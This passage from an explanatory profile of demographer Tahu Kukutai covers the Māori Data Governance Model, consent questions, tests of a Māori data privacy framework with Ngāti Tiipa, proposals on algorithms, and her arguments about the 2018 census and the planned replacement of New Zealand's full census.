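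| Protection | Identify datasets that affect the privacy of a group, and assess the risks of storing them offshore |
| Access, sharing and repatriation | Remove barriers to Māori using their own data, and return data that belongs with them |
| Use and reuse | Refuse to share data that people supplied on the understanding that it would not be shared |
| Quality and system integrity | Record actual and potential harms from data |
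| Classification | Adopt a Māori-designed system for identifying and describing Māori data |

Agencies would struggle to apply the other pou without the last one, data classification. Kukutai and her co-authors reject thresholds, such as treating a dataset as Māori data only if Māori make up a certain share of it, so almost any national dataset would qualify at least in part. They call for a classification system "with urgency" but leave its design to a later project.

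The table uses "should" because the Model has no legal force of its own. Kukutai and colleagues wanted compliance to be compulsory and warned that the Model could become voluntary guidance without proper authority. They suggested a Chief Māori Data Steward with powers like those of the existing government data steward. They also pointed to the Public Service Act, under which a system leader can, with a minister's approval, set standards that chief executives must implement. Their longer-term aim was a dedicated statute. The Privacy Act offers limited help because it protects identifiable individuals and has no provisions for groups.

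They also rely on Te Tiriti, whose second article guarantees Māori authority over their taonga. In a 2021 report on a trade agreement, the Waitangi Tribunal found that the Crown had a heightened duty to protect Māori interests in the digital domain, but it did not specify which kinds of data are taonga in their own right. An agency could accept that finding and still deny that, for example, its payroll records for Māori staff are taonga.

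There is little evidence of adoption. West wrote in November 2025 that uptake of Māori data frameworks was still voluntary, and that agencies often expressed interest without a strategy or budget. Kremer and colleagues found that health organisations had yet to implement the Model meaningfully, and turned it into an 11-item checklist for researchers and agencies. The foreign ministry (MFAT) issued its own plan, the *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024). Payments NZ, an industry body, described the Model's pillars in its *Māori Data Governance Pou* (2024), though that description does not commit anyone to follow the Model.

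Sterling and colleagues have used the Model as an audit tool. They checked the government's COVID Tracer app against 24 criteria drawn from the Model, and it met seven, partly met eight and failed nine. The Model itself cites the app as an example of good decentralised design, because contact-tracing data stayed on the user's phone. Both judgements can be right, because the Model has eight pillars and one good design choice does not satisfy them all. The app also stored registration data on Amazon servers in Australia.

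### Whose consent?

Under the Model, agencies should get people's free, prior and informed consent to use or share their data, and some decisions also need a group's consent. New Zealand law is looser, with an exception for statistics and research. Students did not opt in to the Ministry of Education's Equity Index, for example, which uses 27 variables from linked administrative data (records that agencies collect while delivering services) to estimate how disadvantaged each school's students are. The variables include family contact with prisons and child protection.

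If consent were required and the families with the most contact with those agencies were the most likely to refuse, their schools might look better off than they are and receive less money. Iwi also benefit from secondary uses of data. During the pandemic Te Whata, an online platform that Te Kāhui Raraunga runs for iwi, gave them Ministry of Health vaccination figures for small areas, which they used to decide which streets to visit. Seeking each patient's consent during a vaccination campaign would be hard.

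Group consent raises a different problem. Suppose Aroha wants to upload her DNA to a genealogy website and her cousin Ben objects. Her DNA contains information about him and their wider kin, so Kukutai and her co-authors consider her consent alone inadequate. But if the group can refuse on her behalf, Aroha loses some control over information about her own body. The Model calls for balancing benefits and harms but has no rule for settling such a dispute. The support of "at least one" Māori collective does not settle it either, since Aroha may belong to several iwi that disagree.

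### Testing the ideas with Ngāti Tiipa

Some of these problems came up in Tikanga in Technology, a government-funded research programme. Tikanga means Māori values, customs and correct practice. The programme's Māori Data Privacy Framework is built around four concepts: mana (authority), tapu (what is sacred or restricted), mauri (life force) and hau (vital essence). *The Māori Data Privacy Framework* (Clark, Kukutai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the framework on Ngāti Tiipa's digital archive. Programme staff and the hapū's own research team worked through questions about the data, the hapū's circumstances and the framework.

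Much of the archive comes from public sources such as Māori Land Court minute books and old newspapers, but whānau found that combining the records sometimes revealed trauma, often involving close kin. In the case of Mere, the woman in the baptism register, a court record and a birth certificate that are each harmless alone could together identify the father of a child whose paternity the family kept private. Both Mere's descendants and the father's would have an interest in that information.

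The hapū plans to let registered descendants log in and see their own direct ancestors. That would keep strangers out, but Mere may be a direct ancestor of dozens of people who disagree about what the others should see. Clark and her co-authors listed this kind of access among the things that still needed work.

The framework prompted the team to re-examine earlier decisions and consider how individual whānau could control access to their own material within a collective archive. But it left out whanaungatanga, the kinship and relationships that connect people with one another and with their surroundings. It also needed more practical examples and had no guide for beginners. The four concepts overlapped in practice, so users could not always deal with a problem under one heading.

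This was a fairly easy test, on Kukutai's own hapū. She, Vanessa Clark and the cybersecurity researcher Vanessa Teague had helped to write the framework they were assessing. The hapū had seven years' experience of data sovereignty work and support from several research programmes, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts were not new to its team. A small hapū with no researchers or budget would find the framework much harder to apply. For such groups, the 2023 Model proposes that an independent Māori organisation hold the data and follow the hapū's instructions, though someone in the hapū would still need time to give them.

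In *If It Don't Talk, It's Not Whakapapa Data*, Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai (2026) returned to the same hapū with a more basic question about how to tell what whakapapa data is. Ella Pēpi Tarapa-Dewes, a doctoral student who also descends from Ngāti Tiipa, led two wānanga in late 2024 with 23 members of the hapū. They discussed six scenarios, including a coroner's file, tribal registration, a commercial DNA test and a supermarket trial of facial recognition.

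The coroner's file did not contain a family tree, but one participant recognised the surnames and worked out from the ages that the people were siblings. A younger participant then asked whether a girl in the file was the sister of an elderly woman in the room, and she was. Participants also decided that a digital image of a moko kauae, a woman's chin tattoo, was whakapapa data because of the family story that went with it, and one said that without the story "it's just a tattoo".

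From these discussions, Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai identified three kinds of connection that make something whakapapa data: between relatives living or dead, between people and significant places, and between people and the spiritual realm. The participants checked these themes, but they had already used them to analyse most of the scenarios, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the themes. The study covers one hapū, and other hapū may define whakapapa data differently.

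The finding complicates the Model's plan for classification. If a record becomes whakapapa data only when someone with the right knowledge reads it, or when a computer links it to another record, an archivist cannot classify it permanently. Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai conclude that it is more useful to treat whakapapa data as dynamic and relational than as fixed.

### Algorithms and AI

The Model covers algorithms under use and reuse. By 2023, 27 agencies had signed the government's Algorithm Charter, a commitment to manage the risks of automated decisions. The charter mentions Māori explicitly only once, in a request that agencies include a Māori perspective. Kukutai and colleagues welcomed the charter but doubted that there is a single Māori perspective to include. They also cited a review that found many agencies unsure how to put the charter's principles into practice.

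Kukutai and her co-authors proposed three minimum rights for Māori. People should be able to find out whether anyone is using their data to train a machine or algorithm. They should be free from deceptive, coercive or discriminatory data practices, whether or not anyone intended harm. And they should be able to question and influence the systems that affect them. Kukutai and her co-authors warned that misusing algorithms and AI could lead to false arrests, discrimination in health care and punitive welfare measures. They also wrote that doing nothing about some problems may be better than intervening badly.

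They also wanted a public, plain-language register of government algorithms that might harm Māori. Aroha could learn from the register that an algorithm had assessed her benefit claim, but she would need some form of appeal to find out whether the assessment was fair. The Model notes that few such options exist.

Others have led the more specialised work on AI. Within Tikanga in Technology, Paul Brown, Daniel Wilson and colleagues adapted Te Mana Raraunga's six principles to algorithms in 2024, without Kukutai as a co-author. Te Kāhui Raraunga has since produced an AI framework that builds on the Model. Mikaere explained the framework in RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, saying she did not want AI to make existing bias "more efficient".

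Kukutai's work with Ngāti Tiipa deals with AI on a smaller scale. The hapū's archive requires a login partly to stop scraping, the automated copying of web pages, and the team listed machine learning and large language models among the technologies it needed to monitor. West, writing for the same programme, also sees a possible benefit. Much Māori data sits unlabelled in large government and research collections, and AI might find it by looking for Māori language or references to whakapapa. She adds that such tools could be biased or inaccurate, and that it matters who trains and governs them. A program might well find the surnames in a coroner's file, but the team needed a relative in the room to identify the girl in the file as somebody's sister.

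## Census advice, tribunal evidence and current roles

Kukutai has also argued for Māori authority over data in public disputes, especially about the census, New Zealand's only national source of iwi figures. She sat on the panel that reviewed the troubled 2018 census, and in 2025 she criticised the government's decision to stop holding full censuses.

### The 2018 census

Stats NZ held the census on 6 March 2018 and wanted most people to answer online. In earlier censuses, field staff had delivered paper forms by hand. This time almost every household got a letter with an internet access code, and people generally had to ask for a paper form.

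Kukutai sat on the 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel. In its first report, in September 2019, the panel drew on an earlier independent review to describe what went wrong with the census. Stats NZ had hired too few field staff, some people waited a long time for paper forms, and nobody could save a half-finished online form. Stats NZ had also printed only 4,800 bilingual packs, which made it harder for field staff to engage with Māori households.

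The report gives these total response rates:

| % of each group | 2006 | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 95.1 | 93.2 | 87.5 |
| Māori | 93.7 | 89.7 | 74.3 |
| Pacific peoples | 93.9 | 90.8 | 73.5 |
| Aged 15–29 | 92.8 | 90.3 | 81.1 |

The totals include people who were listed on a household form but did not fill in an individual form. Without them, the 2018 rate was 83.3% for the whole population and 68.2% for Māori, so there are two official figures for Māori. The 2018 rates were interim, but the panel expected the final rates to differ only very slightly.

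Stats NZ filled the gaps with administrative data, mostly from the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), its database linking people's records from tax, health, education and other agencies. For example, if someone was listed on a flatmate's household form but never filled in their own form, Stats NZ would match their name, date of birth and area to the IDI, then copy their ethnicity from a birth or school record and their income from tax data.

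Her cousin Ben does not appear on any form. Stats NZ looks for signs that he has lived in New Zealand in the past two years, such as tax or health records, and takes his most recent address from the sources it considers reliable. If statistical models estimate that the address and household make-up are likely enough to be right, Stats NZ adds Ben to a household in the census file. If it is confident only about his neighbourhood, it assigns him to a meshblock, an area of typically 60 to 120 people, without placing him in a home. Either way, the file now has Ben's age, sex and probably his ethnicity, but the agencies' records are unlikely to include his iwi.

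For the 2018 census, Stats NZ added about 525,000 people from administrative records, or 11% of the final count of 4.7 million, and could place 357,000 of them only in a meshblock. It estimated that the final count missed 1.4% of the population, compared with 2.4% in 2013. The 2018 file therefore covered a larger share of the population than the 2013 file, but had much less information about many people.

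### The panel's findings and the missing iwi data

Stats NZ had convened the panel in August 2018 to give independent advice on these methods. Its eight members included Len Cook, a former Government Statistician, and the biostatistician Thomas Lumley. According to *Census 2018 data quality* (2020), a StatsChat post by one of the members, the Government Statistician intended from the start to publish the panel's reports unedited.

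The panel endorsed the statistical methods and agreed that the added records had improved the data. It also found the count of Māori descent accurate enough for working out electorates. But it rated the quality of the ethnicity data as moderate, whereas Stats NZ had rated it high. It was also unclear whether the public had accepted such extensive use of government records, and whether Māori had given a collective mandate for it.

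Iwi data was the worst affected. By the end of April 2019, Stats NZ had confirmed that it would not release the figures, at a time when Māori needed them most, according to The Spinoff's *Stats NZ won't release iwi data, and that's a problem* (2019). The panel supported withholding them as official statistics but concluded that Stats NZ had "not met their Treaty obligations to Māori". James Shaw, the Statistics Minister, rejected the Treaty finding in an interview with RNZ (2019), saying that the panel had called the data "very high quality". The panel had given that rating to the data on age, sex and the number of residents, but not to the iwi data.

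Te Mana Raraunga, the network Kukutai helped to found, agreed with her panel that Stats NZ should not release the iwi figures as they stood because they were too poor. But it called their absence a huge blow to iwi, especially those negotiating treaty settlements. Stats NZ had recently revised its list of iwi so that the census could count another 32 groups. Because the panel and the network agreed on withholding the figures, the argument was mostly about responsibility.

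The Māori language figures illustrate what can happen when an agency publishes weak data. The 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel (2020) warned in its final report that a comparison with 2013 would show a significant increase in speakers, and that this increase was produced by the methods Stats NZ had used to compensate for the low Māori response. An agency that treated the increase as real might conclude that the language needed less support.

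The panel advised Stats NZ to aim for a response of at least 94% in 2023, to work in genuine partnership with Māori and to avoid a cost-cutting census. It also wanted Stats NZ and iwi to find other ways to measure iwi affiliation, so that the figures would no longer depend on the census alone. Eight people signed the report, which does not identify who proposed what, but Kukutai has since made a similar argument under her own name.

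### The case for replacing the full census

In June 2025 Shane Reti, then Statistics Minister, announced that New Zealand would replace the full census from 2030. Stats NZ would take most information from administrative records, run a smaller survey every year and carry out targeted studies to fill gaps.

Cost was a large part of the government's case. Stats NZ estimated in its *Regulatory Impact Statement* that repeating the 2023 approach in 2028 would cost $400 million over five years, and it had $100 million less than for the 2023 census. Field staff were visiting homes up to 10 times for household surveys, compared with up to three for the 2006 census. A single short collection period also left the census vulnerable to disasters, and Cyclone Gabrielle added $36 million to collection costs in 2023. Even after a large increase in funding, the 2023 response was only slightly better than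 in 2018, and Stats NZ missed its targets for Māori, Pacific peoples and young adults.

Existing records provided data of similar or better quality for about half the census variables, including age, location and birthplace. They could also be used to produce new figures every year. The officials acknowledged that the records had poor coverage of iwi affiliation and little on disability, housing quality or occupation. They expected some loss of accuracy and detail, especially at first.

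Stats NZ also considered holding a full census in 2028 with the money available. It predicted a national response rate of 75 to 80%. At the lower end of that range, the rate for Māori and Pacific peoples would be only about 55 to 60%. This response would have been worse than in 2018. A full census therefore offers better Māori data only if the government spends more on it.

### Kukutai's reply

In the Science Media Centre's *Nationwide census scrapped*, a collection of expert comments on the announcement, Kukutai objected to giving up the census when administrative records had "glaring data gaps", especially for iwi, Māori and Pacific peoples. She expected the country to lose important information on iwi affiliation, language, religion, household arrangements and childlessness. She said iwi data would deteriorate quickly because Stats NZ had no other reliable source covering the whole population.

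A sample survey cannot easily make up for the loss. Stats NZ planned to survey up to 5% of the population each year. An iwi of 2,000 people would have at most about 100 respondents a year, spread across all ages and regions. The iwi could learn roughly how many of its members spoke Māori, but not how many young speakers lived in a particular town. Stats NZ could combine several years of answers to get a larger sample, but the figures would then be less up to date, and current figures were one of the main attractions of the new system.

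She also doubted the savings, arguing that agencies would have to invest heavily in outdated data systems, probably without fixing them within five years, and that the surveys needed to fill the gaps would be expensive. Key agencies had told Stats NZ that they could not improve their records in time within their existing budgets, which was consistent with her view. Stats NZ's statement did not yet put a monetary value on the costs and benefits, so it was hard to test either the government's claim or hers.

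The Netherlands produces a "virtual" census from administrative data at a fraction of the cost of a traditional one. Kukutai gave three reasons why New Zealand could not simply copy it. First, Dutch statisticians can use high-quality municipal records. Second, the Dutch public understands well how the government uses its data. For New Zealand, she cited research commissioned by Stats NZ in which only about a quarter of respondents knew the agency well. Third, the Dutch government does not collect ethnicity data, whereas ethnicity and Te Tiriti remain central to public policy in New Zealand.

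New Zealand also has no national identification number, so Stats NZ has to link records using details such as names and birth dates. If someone uses one surname at the tax office and another at the doctor's, the linking program may miss one of their records or count them twice. Stats NZ acknowledges that such errors matter more without a national number, but notes that other countries without a population register are making similar changes.

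Some experts were more favourable. Rhema Vaithianathan, who directs the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology, agreed that the census had become very expensive and said that tax records were a better source of personal income. But other records had gaps. Ethnicity, for example, was missing from about 30% of police data. She suggested keeping a shorter and possibly less frequent census alongside administrative data for a couple of decades, so that statisticians could find and fix weaknesses in the data before dropping the census. Jesse Whitehead, a colleague of Kukutai's at Te Ngira, also warned that without a full census Stats NZ would lose an important check on its administrative records.

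Whitehead had served on another independent panel, which reviewed options for future censuses. Its ten members generally supported the move to administrative data but recommended one last large census in 2028 first. Stats NZ decided it could not afford to run a full census while building the new system. Kukutai thus disagrees with many supporters of reform partly about timing, but she also questions who should hold the data.

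### Iwi-led data systems

Kukutai wanted investment in systems that iwi run themselves, rather than more collection of iwi data by government agencies, which she said had done it badly so far. In her tribunal evidence, she pointed to three existing examples: the Te Whata platform, a data storage repository called Te Pā Tūwatawata, and a pilot in which iwi collected data for the 2023 census. She cited an RNZ headline that put Māori participation in the pilot areas at up to 92%.

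The pilot's best result, 92%, is well above the national Māori rate in 2018, which suggests that people may answer more readily when their own iwi asks. But the pilot was part of a full census with an official form and a legal duty to respond, so it does not show that iwi could achieve the same coverage alone. An iwi register would also miss people who have never enrolled. Kukutai calls Māori-led collection a "partial solution" to the gaps and says it would need considerable funding. She leaves open whether the Crown would put some of the census savings into it.

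In 2025 she took her criticism to international readers in a *Science* article, *Census in crisis—further erasure of Indigenous Peoples?* She cites the article in her tribunal evidence when arguing that the decision to abandon the full census came at a critical point in the Māori fight for rights and recognition.

### Where the reform stands

The government needed to change the law, which requires a census every five years. New Zealand Parliament's *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* (2026) would move the next census from 2028 to 2030 and make it annual after that. It would also require the Government Statistician to engage with Māori at least every three years on what census data to collect and how. A select committee received 177 submissions, many asking for an independent review first. Its majority recommended passing the bill, but Labour and the Greens opposed it. Labour wanted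 an independent review and independently checked costs first, though it did not object to modernisation in principle.

The committee's report includes some of the Māori response. According to the Greens, Te Mana Raraunga saw potential benefits in the new approach but was not ready to give up the in-person census. Labour agreed with Te Kāhui Raraunga, the trust that published the Māori Data Governance Model, that Stats NZ's promise of "tailored solutions" for Māori relied too much on trust.

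Labour's opposition was decisive because the census helps determine electoral boundaries, and changing it requires the votes of three-quarters of MPs. Farrar (2026), in *We may have a census after all*, quoted a newspaper report that the bill was unlikely to progress before the election. He also doubted that scrapping the census was the right answer to Stats NZ's problems in running it. The New Zealand Parliament's web page for the bill, dated 31 July 2026, lists it as awaiting its second reading.

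The law requires a census in 2028 unless Parliament passes the bill, although Stats NZ had indicated that it would be too late to run one in the usual way. According to interest.co.nz's *Despite funding concerns, Statistics NZ is expected to carry out a 2028* (2026), a former Government Statistician thought it could be done if the agency controlled costs "quite brutally". Work on administrative data has continued. In August, the New Zealand Government's *Cross-government plan to deliver stronger data* (2026) announced a three-year programme to improve agencies' records, including those on ethnicity and occupation.

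### Evidence on Māori women

Kukutai also discussed the reform in her evidence to the Waitangi Tribunal's Mana Wāhine inquiry, which concerns the Crown's treatment of wāhine Māori (Māori women). Past presidents of the Māori Women's Welfare League and other prominent women brought the claim. In December 2025 Kukutai argued that official statistics often make Māori women invisible even though agencies have already collected the information needed to count them.

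Most official population datasets record both sex and ethnicity, but agencies often publish results by one or the other. The following invented figures show what this conceals. Two agencies each have 100 seats on their boards:

| Invented figures | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| **Published totals** | | |
| Women | 50 | 50 |
| Māori | 20 | 20 |
| **Unpublished breakdown** | | |
| Māori women | 16 | 3 |
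| Māori men | 4 | 17 |
| Non-Māori women | 34 | 47 |
| Non-Māori men | 46 | 33 |

The two agencies' published totals are identical, and both appear to have equal numbers of women and men. Yet Māori women hold 16 seats at Agency A and three at Agency B. The totals show only that the number of Māori women at each agency is between zero and 20.

Kukutai's real example was the government's annual stocktake of public sector boards. The Ministry for Women's website breaks down the stocktake data by gender or by ethnicity, but not by both together. Readers have to calculate the number of Māori women from descriptions in the report, and cannot do so for individual ministerial portfolios. Researchers can get more detail from the IDI, but they need statistical expertise and generally do not publish the datasets openly.

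She also said that few official sources cover matters such as Māori women's role in carrying whakapapa and collective identity. Te Kupenga, the Māori wellbeing survey she had used in her work on iwi sex ratios, covered them, but the government had run it only in 2013 and 2018.

Kukutai asked "kei a wai te mana?", or who has the authority, and answered that Māori should decide what data to share, with whom and on what terms. She said, "I am not advocating for the Crown to collect more data". She also did not want it to break down all its datasets by sex and ethnicity together and open them to anyone.

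Her main concern was harm from the way others use the data. For example, an agency could publish detailed figures on Māori women in prison and present them in a way that blames the women while ignoring how police and courts treat them. More detail would make the women more visible without giving them any say over the interpretation. Small numbers also create a privacy risk. If an agency published the pay of the three Māori women on its board, colleagues could probably identify them.

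The move to administrative data made the question of authority more pressing for Kukutai. People know when they are filling in a census form, but agencies create records whenever someone visits a doctor or applies for a benefit. She considered free, prior and informed consent "almost impossible to uphold" under those conditions. Māori women might not know what data agencies were generating about them or how others were using it.

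Kukutai attributed the gaps to the Crown's priorities. She quoted research by Annie Te One, who found that officials had known since at least 1998 that data on Māori public servants was inadequate. This long delay is good evidence of neglect, though habit and confidentiality rules could also explain why some tables show only one characteristic at a time. The board stocktake seems easier to fix than the wider system. The ministry could publish a national count of Māori women on boards now, with little risk to privacy, while Māori and the Crown work out who should control more sensitive data.

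As a remedy, she urged the Crown to implement the Māori Data Governance Model and said it had "no valid reasons" not to, though she acknowledged that this would take considerable investment in infrastructure and staff. The tribunal can generally only make recommendations, so even after a favourable report, the government would still decide whether to fund the model.

### Posts and honours

In December 2025 Kukutai was Professor of Demography at Te Ngira. In June 2025 the Science Media Centre listed her as Pou Matarua (co-director) of Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, the national centre for Māori research. She disclosed to the Science Media Centre that she had done work for Te Kāhui Raraunga and the Data Iwi Leaders Group. Those connections give her first-hand knowledge of the iwi-led systems she recommends and an interest in their success.

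Royal Society Te Apārangi awarded her the Te Rangi Hiroa Medal in 2025 for her work on Indigenous demography and data sovereignty. By the end of that year she was an elected Fellow of the society and a Life Member of the Population Association of New Zealand. Her other honours include the Hill Tinsley Medal of the New Zealand Association of Scientists.
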